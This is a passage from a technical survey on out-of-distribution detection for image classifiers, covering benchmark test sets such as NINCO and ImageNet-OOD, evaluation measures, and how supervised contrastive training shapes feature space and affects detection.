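Early tests used small images, often with CIFAR-10 for the known classes and SVHN for the unseen ones. This pairing is fairly easy because house numbers look nothing like animals and vehicles. CIFAR-100 is harder to tell from CIFAR-10 because both come from the same larger collection and differ mainly in their classes. Liang and colleagues, who proposed LogitGap, tested softmax confidence on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and found an FPR95 of 25.8% for SVHN and 53.1% for CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues left out two other popular test sets, LSUN-R and TIN-R, because their images contain obvious artifacts that make detection trivial.

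Researchers later moved to full-size photographs, with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K as the known classes. Four test sets became common: 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species selected from iNaturalist, two sets of scenes (SUN and Places), and Textures, which has 5,640 images of 47 kinds of pattern. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) used the same four sets to test CLIP on several lists of known classes. With car models as the known classes, the average AUROC was 0.999, but few plants or landscapes are easily mistaken for cars.

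For ImageNet-1K, OpenOOD v1.5 keeps iNaturalist and Textures in its far-OOD group, along with OpenImage-O, a varied set of web photographs. The near-OOD group contains the harder sets, SSB-hard and NINCO. The best near-OOD AUROC in the benchmark was 0.822, from ASH on a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which mixes randomly altered copies of each training image. The same combination scored 0.961 on the far-OOD group.

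Zhang and colleagues also ran a "full-spectrum" test, which adds corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and a newly collected set of images to the known concepts. Most detectors lost more than 10 percentage points of near-OOD AUROC. The AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 0.760 to 0.608, and the best combination of training method and detector reached only 0.697. The standard test therefore overstates how well a detector would work when some images of known concepts are blurry.

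### Choosing unseen classes by meaning

Vaze and colleagues objected that popular tests lacked a clear definition of a class. A network trained on airplanes, automobiles, ships and trucks might have to reject bees, porcupines and babies, which it could do by responding to something as simple as color or background. Their Semantic Shift Benchmark therefore uses datasets whose classes are all variants of one thing: bird species (CUB), car models or aircraft models.

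The bird photographs come with labels for 312 visible attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Vaze and colleagues compared species by how often each attribute occurs in them. They used 100 species as known classes and sorted the other 100 by how much they resemble a known one. A "hard" unseen bird might share its bill shape and foot color with a known species.

For ImageNet, they used WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree and supplies ImageNet's class names. For each candidate class, they added up the lengths of the paths through the tree to the 1,000 known classes. The 1,000 candidates with the largest totals became the easy set, and the 1,000 with the smallest became the hard set. The table shows the AUROC of maximum logit on a ResNet-50.

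| Known classes | Easy unseen classes | Hard unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bird species | 0.883 | 0.793 |
| 50 aircraft models | 0.907 | 0.823 |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.787 | 0.728 |

The number of unseen classes affected performance much less than their similarity to the known classes did. When Vaze and colleagues drew ImageNet's unseen classes at random, increasing their number from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered performance by only about 0.6 percentage points.

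### Confusion log probability

WordNet distances and bird attributes need labels that most datasets lack. Winkens and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed a measure that relies on a classifier's mistakes instead. The idea is to train several classifiers on labelled images of both the known and the unseen classes, then see how much probability they give to the known classes when shown an unseen one:

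CLP = ln [ (1/n) Σ_i Σ_k p_k(x_i) ]

The x_i are n test images of unseen classes, k runs over the known classes only, and p_k is the average probability from the classifiers. If the classifiers give the known classes an average probability of 10% for pictures of dogs, the confusion log probability (CLP) is ln 0.1, or −2.3. If the average is 0.01% for handwritten digits, the CLP is −9.2. A value closer to zero means the unseen classes are nearer to the known ones.

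The measure is useful for designing a test but not for running a detector, because it requires labelled images of the unseen classes. It can also underestimate how hard a test will be. The classifiers learn what distinguishes dogs from cats, while a detector's network may have trained only on cats, airplanes and trucks. Dogs could then have a fairly low CLP and still be almost impossible to detect, as they were with the Mahalanobis score in Li and colleagues' experiment.

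### Known objects in the "unseen" sets

A test set of unseen classes should contain no objects from known classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked this for ImageNet-1K in *In or Out?* by inspecting 400 random images from each of the common test sets. The table shows the share of images that contained an object from one of the 1,000 known classes, excluding unclear cases.

| Test set | Images with a known object |
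|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors affect whole classes. Places includes hayfields, although "hay" is an ImageNet class, and the Semantic Shift Benchmark treats the rainbow lorikeet as new even though "lorikeet" is a known class. Other errors affect only individual images, such as a zebra among the images of stripes in Textures.

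Test images of novel concepts that also contain known objects count against the better classifier. In one image, a flying fox hangs near some oranges. A vision transformer recognised the oranges, which are a known class, and its high confidence counted as an error. A ResNet-50 misclassified the scene as a squirrel monkey, but its low confidence counted as a correct rejection.

The effect can make the ranking of detectors meaningless. Suppose a perfect detector ranks every truly unseen image below all the known ones, and treats the mislabelled images like other known images. On the easy ImageNet set of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, its AUROC would be 0.466 × 1 + 0.534 × 0.5, or about 0.73. Vaze and colleagues measured 0.787 for maximum logit on the same set. An ordinary detector can outscore a perfect one, presumably because it gives lower scores to known objects that are small, partly hidden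 or in the background.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a clean replacement, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"). They chose 64 classes that seemed difficult and truly new, 35 of them from Species and the rest from collections of food, indoor objects and other photographs. They were strict about borderline cases, excluding Sumatran orangutans because one of the names for ImageNet's orangutan class could include them, but keeping northern elephant seals because they lack the external ears of sea lions. The three researchers then looked at every image themselves and removed any that showed or might show a known object, or that didn't show the intended class, leaving 5,879 images.

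They also removed the known objects from their samples of the older test sets and retested a vision transformer. On Species, the FPR95 fell by 25.6 percentage points for softmax confidence and by 33.2 for the Mahalanobis score. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. Both detectors were better than they had appeared in the original tests, and the gap between them was wider.

The next table gives the average FPR95 over NINCO's 64 classes. The first transformer was pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K, and the other two networks were trained only on ImageNet-1K.

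| Score | Transformer, ImageNet-21K | Transformer, ImageNet-1K only | ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 51.9% | 69.5% | 72.4% |
| Energy | 36.9% | 68.1% | 77.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 62.7% | 73.6% | 77.9% |
| ViM | 32.6% | 69.4% | 78.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 27.5% | 60.0% | 85.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 31.2% | 57.1% | 69.5% |

The Mahalanobis score was the best of these on the pretrained transformer and the worst on the ResNet-50. Even the best combination failed on some classes. It accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confuse with sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which they confuse with bagels. An average over classes hides such failures, so Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting results for each class. Because they chose difficult classes, the average also doesn't estimate how often a detector would fail in ordinary use.

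They also wrote 17 simple checks with artificial images, such as plain black or white ones, which a camera might produce when it breaks or something covers the lens. A detector fails a check if its FPR95 exceeds 10%. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed more than one check on at least 21 of 26 networks, despite good results on photographs. On a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, ViM and Mahalanobis accepted every black, white and grey image.

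### New classes or new appearances?

Even after known objects are removed from the unseen images, a detector can respond to a difference in source website or photographic style instead of the class. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to remove such differences by taking the unseen classes from ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected by the same process as ImageNet-1K's. Li and colleagues later used these photographs to compare detectors with an oracle.

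They first removed the known classes and everything above or below them in WordNet, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also removed all organisms, since categories such as "herbivore" overlap with known animals in ways that WordNet doesn't record, and classes that a network might reasonably classify as variants of a known one. Finally, they spent about 26 hours checking the remaining classes and images by hand, to exclude pairs that people struggle to tell apart, such as violins and violas. The remaining 31,807 images from 637 classes provide a clean test for new objects, but they don't test whether a detector recognizes new animals or plants as novel.

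Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks and averaged the AUROC. The middle columns of the table compare ordinary ImageNet photographs with images of new classes from OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD. In the last column, the known images are sketches of ImageNet's classes and the unseen ones are ImageNet-OOD photographs.

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD |
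|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.410 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.399 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.318 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.418 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH was 5.5 points better than softmax confidence. On ImageNet-OOD it was slightly worse, and none of the nine detectors beat softmax confidence by as much as one point. Every detector was more likely to reject a sketch of a known object than a photograph of a new one, and this was worse for the newer scores. With ViM, a random sketch of a known class scored as more familiar than a random photograph of a new class only 32% of the time.

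Sketches differ greatly from photographs, so Yang and colleagues also compared images at similar distances from the training data. They measured each image's distance to the nearest ImageNet photograph using features from a separate network, which was trained on other images without labels. At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct still detected artistic renditions of known classes more easily than new classes. This comparison depends on whether the separate network's distances reflect differences in style and content fairly, which is hard to establish.

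A test on untrained networks avoids that difficulty. Five ResNet-50s with random weights had learned no classes, so no images should have counted as familiar. Yet detectors tended to reject blurred images and accept noisy ones, while detection on ImageNet-OOD stayed close to chance. Detectors therefore respond partly to how a network processes images even without training.

Some of the apparent gain from maximum logit also had little to do with new classes. Maximum logit ranked the ImageNet-OOD images almost identically to softmax confidence but gave higher scores to known images that the network had misclassified. This raises the AUROC for new classes and makes the detector worse at catching wrong answers. When Yang and colleagues counted misclassified known images as ones to reject, softmax confidence scored 0.869 and maximum logit 0.841.

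These results are strong evidence against newer scores on standard convolutional networks, but not on every model. On NINCO, the Mahalanobis score had roughly half the error of softmax confidence for the pretrained transformer. However, that network had trained on more than 21,000 classes, so the unseen classes may not have been entirely new to it.

### Novel relative to what?

CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, so a class missing from the user's list may still have appeared in its training data. Ming et al. and Miyai et al. count such a class as unseen because they define novelty relative to the task.

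This definition fits many practical uses. A system that sorts photographs into a shop's product categories should reject a picture of a dog whether or not the model's training data included dogs. The definition fits less well when the aim is to find something nobody has described, such as a new type of tumour. A model whose training data included dogs can represent how they differ from cats, so a good result on dogs doesn't show that it would detect an animal absent from all its training data.

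Overlap between pretraining data and the classes meant to be novel seems to affect results. In Vaze and colleagues' experiments, a vision transformer departed from the trend linking accuracy to detection, and they noted that it had been pretrained on classes from the "unseen" sets. Li and colleagues found the same advantage among some of their strongest models. Pretraining on ImageNet would also have exposed networks to some of the birds, cars and aircraft in the Semantic Shift Benchmark. Vaze and colleagues instead pretrained on unlabelled scene photographs, and *SphOR* (2025) reports results both with and without ImageNet pretraining.

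Bitterwolf and colleagues tested whether pretraining on ImageNet-21K helps because networks have already seen some of the test classes. They used an ImageNet-21K classifier to find which NINCO classes overlapped with its 21,843 classes, then compared networks with and without that pretraining. If prior exposure explained the advantage, pretraining should have helped more on the overlapping classes. They found no substantial difference, which suggests that pretraining helps mostly by producing better features in general.

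Pretraining on a class doesn't guarantee that a detector will reject it, either. A transformer trained to recognise the ImageNet-21K classes labelled 92% of the Galápagos fur seals as fur seals and 6% as sea lions. But the best detector on NINCO, which used a transformer pretrained on the same collection, accepted 98% of the fur seals as known. The network may have lost the distinction when it was fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, or the Mahalanobis score may have failed to use it.

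Such checks are much harder for CLIP. OpenAI has not released the 400 million image-caption pairs it trained CLIP on, so outsiders can't count how many show a given class. The captions also aren't limited to a fixed list of classes, as ImageNet-21K's labels are. A more convincing test of novelty would use objects that didn't exist when the training data was collected.

### What the measures hide

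Test sets often contain far more unseen images than a system would meet in use. OpenOOD v1.5 compares 45,000 known ImageNet images with 49,000 from SSB-hard. As the earlier example with 1% unseen pictures showed, AUROC and FPR95 don't reflect this ratio. More generally, if a share π of all inputs is unseen and the FPR95 is F, the share of alarms that are correct is

π(1 − F) / [π(1 − F) + 0.05(1 − π)]

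The formula includes 0.05 because the threshold rejects 5% of known inputs by definition. The table shows the formula's results for 10,000 inputs and an FPR95 of 40%, which is better than most of the NINCO results above.

| Unseen inputs | Unseen inputs caught | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 3,000 | 250 | 92% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 600 | 450 | 57% |
| 100 (1%) | 60 | 495 | 11% |
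| 10 (0.1%) | 6 | about 500 | 1% |

Most alarms would be false even with an FPR95 of zero. If 100 of 10,000 inputs were unseen, the detector would catch all 100 but still raise the same 495 false alarms, so only one alarm in six would be correct. To improve that ratio, the user has to lower the threshold so that the detector rejects fewer known inputs. FPR95 doesn't measure how many unseen inputs it would still catch at that setting.

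Some papers add a third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which does depend on the ratio of known to novel images and can therefore be misleading. With CLIP and LogitGap, Liang and colleagues report a higher AUPR on NINCO (0.964) than on ImageNet-OOD (0.862), although the AUROC is lower on NINCO (0.765 against 0.803). They count known images as the positives, and ImageNet's 50,000 validation images far outnumber NINCO's 5,879. Ranking the images at random would give an AUPR of about 0.89 on NINCO, compared with 0.61 on ImageNet-OOD.

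Vaze and colleagues also report the open-set classification rate (OSCR), which, unlike the previous measures, accounts for whether accepted images get the right label. It tracks how many known images a system both accepts and labels correctly as the threshold changes. For bird species, maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.883 on the easy unseen classes but an OSCR of 0.798.

### Results on the hard sets

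Published results vary more with the model and its pretraining than with the date. The table lists strong results from 2023 to 2025. "Maximum cosine" is the largest cosine between an image's features and any class's weight vector.

| Test set | Model | Score | AUROC | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K | Mahalanobis | 0.950 | 2023 |
| NINCO | EfficientNetV2, ImageNet-1K only | Relative Mahalanobis | 0.889 | 2023 |
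| NINCO | CLIP, no further training | LogitGap | 0.765 | 2025 |
| SSB-hard and NINCO | ResNet-50 with AugMix | ASH | 0.822 | 2023 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 13 convolutional networks | Maximum cosine | 0.807 | 2023 |
| ImageNet-OOD | CLIP, no further training | LogitGap | 0.803 | 2025 |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Bitterwolf and colleagues average over NINCO's classes, for example, and the ASH result includes SSB-hard, which contains many known objects. CLIP used only the class names, while the other networks trained on labelled ImageNet photographs.

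Models have continued to improve in 2026, so these figures are a lower bound on the best current performance. Even the highest, 0.950, comes with an average FPR95 of 27.5%.

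## How supervised contrastive training arranges the feature space

Most of the networks in these tests were trained with the cross-entropy loss, which compares each picture with one weight vector per class. Supervised contrastive training (SupCon) instead compares pictures with each other, pulling together the features of pictures from the same class and pushing apart those from different classes. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues, 2020) proposed it to make classifiers more accurate, and it raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 78.2% to 78.7%. It matters for detection because it acts directly on the distances between features, which many detection scores, such as nearest neighbours and the Mahalanobis distance, depend on.

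### Building the loss

One training step works like this:

1. Take a batch of N labelled pictures and alter each one twice at random, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. This gives 2N altered pictures, or views.
2. Pass every view through the encoder and divide the resulting features by their length.
3. Pass these features through a small projection network, which reduces 2,048 numbers to 128, and scale the result to length one again. Call it z.
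4. Treat each view in turn as the anchor. Its positives are all the other views of the same class, including the second view of the same picture. Its negatives are the views of all other classes.
5. Compute the loss for every anchor and adjust both networks to lower the total.

For anchor i, the loss is

L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_p ln [ exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_a exp(z_i · z_a / τ) ]

The first sum runs over the positives, P(i), and the second over every view in the batch except the anchor. Because the vectors have length one, z_i · z_p is their cosine similarity. The temperature τ is usually 0.1. After training, Khosla and colleagues discard the projection network and train a linear classifier on the encoder's features to predict labels.

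Suppose the anchor is a view of a cat. Its cosine similarity is 0.5 with its one positive, and 0.1 and −0.2 with its two negatives, a truck and an airplane. Dividing by the temperature τ = 0.1 gives 5, 1 and −2, whose exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 0.1. The loss is −ln(148.4 / 151.3), or about 0.019. With τ = 1 it would be 0.77, so at a low temperature a moderate gap in cosine similarity is enough to bring the loss close to zero.

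The earlier, label-free version of the loss has the same form but only one positive per anchor, the other view of the same picture. It treats every other picture as a negative, even one of the same class. Suppose the batch also contains a second cat, whose cosine similarity to the anchor is 0.2. The label-free loss is then 0.067, and training can lower it by pushing the two cats apart. The supervised loss is 1.57 because it counts the second cat as another positive, so training can lower it by pulling the cats together.

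Averaging over the positives outside the logarithm is important. If the average is inside, the loss for the two cats is 0.71, already close to its minimum of ln 2 = 0.69, because one nearby positive makes up for a distant one. This version reached only 67.4% accuracy on ImageNet.

### What the gradient moves

Write P_ia for the softmax share of view a, meaning its exponential divided by the sum over all views except the anchor. The gradient with respect to the anchor's vector is then

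∂L_i/∂z_i = (1/τ) [ Σ_p (P_ip − 1/|P(i)|) z_p + Σ_n P_in z_n ]

where n runs over the negatives. Training moves the anchor in the opposite direction. With one positive at 0.5 and negatives at 0.1 and −0.2, it moves towards the positive with a weight of 0.19 and away from the negatives with weights of 0.18 and 0.009. The negative at 0.1 gets about 20 times the push of the one at −0.2. At τ = 1, the ratio would be only 1.35. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on hard negatives, which are pictures of other classes that resemble the anchor.

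With two positives, each has a target share of 1/2. The anchor's other view, which is nearer with a similarity of 0.5, has a share of 0.94, while the second cat has 0.05. The step therefore moves the anchor towards the second cat with a weight of 4.5 and away from its other view with a weight of 4.4. The pulls are equal only when all the positives are equally close to the anchor.

*Tuned Contrastive Learning* (2023) points out that large batches weaken the push from each hard negative, because every additional positive enlarges the sum in the denominator. If the first example had ten positives at similarity 0.5 instead of one, the negative at 0.1 would contribute a 0.0018 share of that sum instead of 0.018.

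### Alignment and uniformity

For an anchor with one positive, the loss is the sum of two terms:

L_i = −z_i · z_p / τ + ln Σ_a exp(z_i · z_a / τ)

In the first example, the two terms are −5 and 5.019. The first rewards alignment, which means positives have similar features. The second rewards uniformity, which means features spread out over the sphere of unit-length vectors. The names "alignment" and "uniformity" come from *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020), which studied the label-free loss. In that loss, alignment applies only to views of the same picture, so uniformity spreads individual pictures apart. In the supervised version, alignment pulls each whole class together, and uniformity mainly separates the classes.

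Wang and Isola also explain why the vectors need a fixed length. Without that constraint, training could make the softmax arbitrarily sharp just by lengthening the features. Doubling every vector in the example would quadruple the dot products and cut the loss from 0.019 to about 0.0000001 without changing any angles. Growing logits lower the cross-entropy loss in the same way.

### One point per class

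In *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021), Graf, Hofer and colleagues worked out which arrangement of the training features minimizes the supervised contrastive loss. They assumed an encoder that can produce any arrangement, the same number of pictures in each class, and at least K − 1 feature dimensions for K classes. Under these assumptions, the loss reaches its minimum only if every class shrinks to a single point and the cosine between any two of these points is −1/(K − 1), which makes them equally far apart. Pearce and colleagues described the same even spacing for a classifier's weight vectors.

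The proof has to cover all possible batches together, because the best arrangement for one batch depends on how many pictures of each class it contains. As a check, Graf and colleagues placed 12 points from three classes on a circle and minimised the loss over all 167,960 possible batches of nine. The average loss was 12.12016, compared with a theoretical minimum of 12.12015.

Nearly the same result has been proved for cross-entropy. If feature length is bounded, each class's features again shrink to a single point, the points are equally spaced, and each class's weight vector lies in the direction of that class's point. Researchers call this state neural collapse.

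Even if both losses lead to the same arrangement, the choice between them may matter to a detector because the theorems cover only the training pictures. Two networks could place cats, trucks and airplanes identically, yet one could put dogs, a new class, on top of the cats while the other put them in the empty space between classes. Contrastive training would be the better choice only if it made the second outcome more likely.

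### Does unit length explain a difference?

Contrastive training fixes the length of the features, so it can't lower the loss by making them longer. A classifier can still be highly confident if its logits are cosines divided by the temperature τ. A cosine can be as high as 1, so these logits can reach 1/τ, which is 10 at τ = 0.1.

Suppose the three classes have prototypes 120 degrees apart, and a dog has a cosine of 0.5 with the cat prototype and −0.25 with the other two. Its logits are 5, −2.5 and −2.5, which give "cat" a confidence of 0.999. A typical cat with a cosine of 0.95 gets a confidence of 0.999999. The cosines differ clearly, but both confidences are nearly 1.

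The linear classifier that Khosla and colleagues train afterwards has weights of unrestricted size, so its logits have no fixed upper limit. A detector benefits from the fixed feature length only if it measures angles or distances between unit-length features. The loss ignores the length of the vector before normalisation. *Positive Difference Distribution for Image Outlier Detection using Normalizing Flows* (2022), which fits a density model to features from label-free training, found that normalising them first improved detection. The original length can still carry some information, though, and some detectors for contrastive networks use it as their score.

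Cross-entropy training can also use unit-length features. The NormFace variant normalises both the features and the class weights, drops the constants b_k and divides by a temperature. *Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared NormFace with the standard methods on the CIFAR-100 training images, using the effective rank, which counts the directions in which vectors vary but gives weak directions less weight.

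| Measure | Full collapse | Cross-entropy | NormFace | SupCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank within classes | 0 | 96.4 | 13.6 | 7.5 |
| Effective rank of the class means | 99 | 57.1 | 96.2 | 66.7 |
| Average gap between features of the same class | 0 | 1.05 | 0.06 | 0.34 |

NormFace came closer to full collapse than SupCon on two of the three measures. Much of the difference in geometry between SupCon and ordinary cross-entropy may therefore come from the fixed length of the feature vectors rather than from comparing pictures with each other.

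### Real training stops short of the optimum

Neither standard method in the table reaches the arrangement in the theorems. Cross-entropy stays further away on all three measures, partly because it does not constrain the lengths of the features. Training usually penalizes large classifier weights, and a network can reduce this penalty without changing the logits by shrinking the weights and enlarging the features.

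Graf and colleagues had found a similar difference with ResNet-18s. After 100,000 training steps on CIFAR-10, the contrastive loss was 824.73, against a minimum of 824.49, while the cross-entropy loss was about three times its minimum. The two losses have different scales, so angles are a more informative comparison. Contrastive training left smaller angles between the training features and their class means, and spaced the means more evenly, than cross-entropy did.

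The architecture accounts for some of the remaining gap. A standard ResNet ends with a ReLU, so none of its features are negative and no two class means can be more than 90 degrees apart. The ideal angle is 96 degrees for ten classes but almost exactly 90 for a hundred, so the restriction is noticeable on CIFAR-10 and negligible on CIFAR-100.

The two losses also respond differently to wrong labels. As Graf and colleagues randomised a larger share of the labels, the number of steps needed to fit them all grew roughly linearly under cross-entropy, but faster under contrastive training. On CIFAR-10, the contrastive network could no longer fit all the labels once more than 80% were corrupted. Graf and colleagues suggest this is because the contrastive loss for each picture depends on the others in its batch, whereas cross-entropy treats each picture separately. A network that resists memorising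 wrong labels may rely more on features that members of a class share, which might help with unseen classes, but the experiment didn't test that.

Stopping short of the optimum can therefore explain why the two kinds of training produce different features. It doesn't show which features are better for detection, because the theorems don't cover unseen classes for either kind of training.

### Does contrastive training learn more varied features?

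A third explanation concerns which features the encoder learns. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry, 2022) argues, as Li and colleagues do, that cross-entropy rewards only features that separate the known classes. Label-free contrastive training has to distinguish every picture from every other, so the encoder should retain much more about each one. Supervised contrastive training falls in between because it favours features shared by pictures of the same class.

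In *Know Yourself Better*, Xu, Keuper and Kao (2024) tested whether more varied features improve detection. They trained a small network to distinguish blue circles from red rectangles on a black background, which it could do by colour alone. A second network also had to recognise red circles, so it needed both colour and shape. The unseen class was blue rectangles.

To check what the networks had learned, they retrained the later layers on unfilled outlines, which have no useful colour. The second network had evidently learned more about shape, since it was more accurate than the first both with only the first layer fixed (83% against 73%) and with all but the final layer fixed (72% against 62%).

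The second network was also the better detector, with an AUROC of 0.991 for softmax confidence, compared with 0.982 for the first network. The second network also scored higher using the Mahalanobis distance (0.915 compared with 0.897) and the length of the feature vector (0.970 compared with 0.811). The first network's high scores mean that it had also learned something about shape, even though its task didn't require this. The experiment was small, with 50 test images per class, and the second network had 50% more training images than the first.

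Xu and colleagues then divided CIFAR-100 into five groups of 20 classes, each with one class from every broader category, such as one kind of tree. They trained classifiers on one to four of the groups and used the fifth as the unseen classes. Networks trained on more groups detected the unseen classes better, and their features were better for telling those classes apart. Accuracy on the known classes stayed about the same. More groups also meant more training pictures, so varied features may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the result agrees with Dietterich and Guyer's finding that auxiliary classes improve detection.

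All these networks were ordinary classifiers, so the experiments support a link between varied features and detection but don't show that contrastive training produces such features. It may do so because, at a low temperature, the loss concentrates on hard negatives, and separating a cat from a very similar picture of another class takes finer features than separating it from a truck. The random colour changes also make colour a less reliable shortcut, although ordinary training can use the same changes. But if all the known classes are as different as cats, trucks and airplanes, there are few hard negatives, and SupCon does little more than cross-entropy to encourage features that distinguish a cat from a dog.

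Khosla and colleagues' results do not show that SupCon learns richer features than cross-entropy or label-free training. They fine-tuned ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet on 12 other image datasets, and the average score was 84.3 after SupCon pretraining, 84.7 after cross-entropy and 84.8 after label-free training. This is a weak test because fine-tuning lets the encoder learn features it lacked after pretraining.

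Xu and colleagues found that the temperature changes what a contrastive network learns. Networks trained at different temperatures agreed less often about unseen pictures than networks trained at the same one, and combining their features gave better accuracy on the known classes. Adding detection scores from three temperatures gave an average AUROC of 0.796 on TinyImageNet, compared with 0.785 for the best single temperature. A single contrastive network therefore seems to miss some of the useful features in its training pictures.

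### What tight classes gain and lose

Tight classes make it easier to set a threshold. Suppose a dog has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the cat prototype. If 95% of cats have a similarity above 0.9, a detector with a threshold of 0.9 accepts those cats and rejects the dog. If the cats are more spread out and the threshold has to be 0.6 to accept 95% of them, the detector accepts the dog too.

An encoder can make a class tight by discarding the differences between its members, such as the varied muzzles of cats. A dog that differs from a cat mainly in its muzzle then ends up at the same point as the cats. The complete loss of variation within classes is called class collapse.

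Adding some of the label-free loss counteracts it, because that loss pushes pictures of the same class apart. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, analysed the mixture

L = (1 − α) L_supervised + α L_label-free

They measured the variance within a class, which is the average squared distance of its features from their mean. At the optimum, this variance and the variance between the class means add up to exactly 1, so any extra detail within classes comes at the expense of separation between them. For K classes of n pictures each, and enough feature dimensions, they proved that the optimum avoids collapse exactly when

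α > (Kn − 1 + E) / (Kn − n + nE), where E = exp(K / ((K − 1)τ))

With ten classes and very many pictures, α must exceed 0.80 at a temperature of τ = 0.9 and 0.55 at τ = 0.5. At τ = 0.1, with 200 pictures per class, an α above about 0.005 is enough. A low temperature helps because it more strongly pushes apart pictures that are already close together.

Xu and colleagues found that lower temperatures made classes tighter, which seems to conflict with this result, but they used the supervised loss alone. The optimum of that loss is full collapse at any temperature. A low temperature strengthens the pull between positives, which may bring training closer to that optimum.

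To find out how much variation is useful, Lee and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes with τ = 0.1 and different values of α. They then kept each encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier on its features for each of 11 other image datasets. The table shows the accuracy for some values of α.

| Label-free share α | Variance within classes | Average accuracy | Bird species | Dog breeds |
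|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 68.0% | 36.1% | 62.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 69.1% | 38.5% | 62.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 68.4% | 36.5% | 60.7% |
| 1 | 0.830 | 63.1% | 30.4% | 46.2% |

A moderate amount of variation gave the best results, but the gain over the supervised loss alone was only about one percentage point. Dropping the labels entirely hurt results much more. Nearly collapsed classes may have hurt results so little because the linear classifiers used the encoder's features from before the projection network, while Lee and colleagues measured the variance after it. The encoder can keep details that the projection network removes.

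Koromilas and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with this. One of their losses, NONL, uses unit-length features and compares each class's weight vector with the whole batch. Its features were much closer to collapse than those of cross-entropy on CIFAR, yet it transferred better, with an average score of 70.7 against 67.0 on eight other datasets. A method that fixes the class weights at equally spaced points in advance also produced tighter classes than cross-entropy, but its average was only 54.6. Tightness alone therefore doesn't determine how much useful detail the encoder keeps. Koromilas and colleagues acknowledge that collapsed features may make it harder to draw finer distinctions within a broad class.

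These transfer tests measure whether a linear classifier can recognise new classes after training on labelled pictures of them. A detector has no labelled pictures of the new classes, so it may fail to use detail that the encoder kept, as Li and colleagues found when they compared detectors with oracles.

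## Whether supervised contrastive training improves detection

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether contrastive training makes an encoder better for detecting unseen classes. One reason is that other things often change along with the loss. Researchers may train contrastive networks for longer or with stronger augmentation (random changes to the training pictures), and the detectors often use a different score. Any of these changes can improve detection on its own.

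### The first claims

Winkens and colleagues argued in 2020 that contrastive training makes an encoder learn features that aren't needed for classification. They illustrated this with points in a plane. The two known classes differ only in their first coordinate, so a classifier can separate them without using the second, which a detector needs to recognise the unseen points. Contrastive training raised the AUROC in this example from 0.67 to 1.00.

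For photographs, they attached two output networks to one ResNet-50 encoder, one for the label-free contrastive loss and one for class labels. They first trained with the label-free loss alone for many epochs (passes through the training data), then for fewer epochs with

L = L_label-free + λ L_cross-entropy

Their score fits a separate Gaussian to each class. Leaving out a constant, it is

S = max_c [ −(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c) − ln det Σ_c ]

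Each class has its own covariance matrix Σ_c here, so classes can differ in shape and size, which the standard Mahalanobis score doesn't allow.

With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the unseen ones, Winkens and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.929. The improvement was largest for unseen classes that resemble known ones, such as leopards, which look like CIFAR-10's cats and dogs. However, their method combines label-free contrastive training with cross-entropy, so it doesn't test the supervised contrastive loss (SupCon). It also adds a long first training stage and label smoothing to the usual method, and we can't tell from the 0.929 alone how much each of these contributed.

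Label-free training normally treats every altered copy of a picture as a positive. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020), short for "contrasting shifted instances", instead treats some copies, such as rotated ones, as negatives. A rotated cat stands in for an unseen input, and the encoder must learn to separate it from the upright cat. An extra classifier learns to identify each picture's rotation. Using rotated copies as negatives improved detection, but it did not improve the features for ordinary classification.

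The basic CSI score multiplies two numbers, the cosine similarity to the closest training picture and the length of the feature vector:

S = max_i cos(z, z_i) · ‖z‖

An input with a cosine of 0.9 and a length of 20 scores 0.9 × 20 = 18, while one with a cosine of 0.8 and a length of 12 scores 9.6. The full detector repeats this calculation for each rotation, adds the rotation classifier's output, and averages over random alterations of the input.

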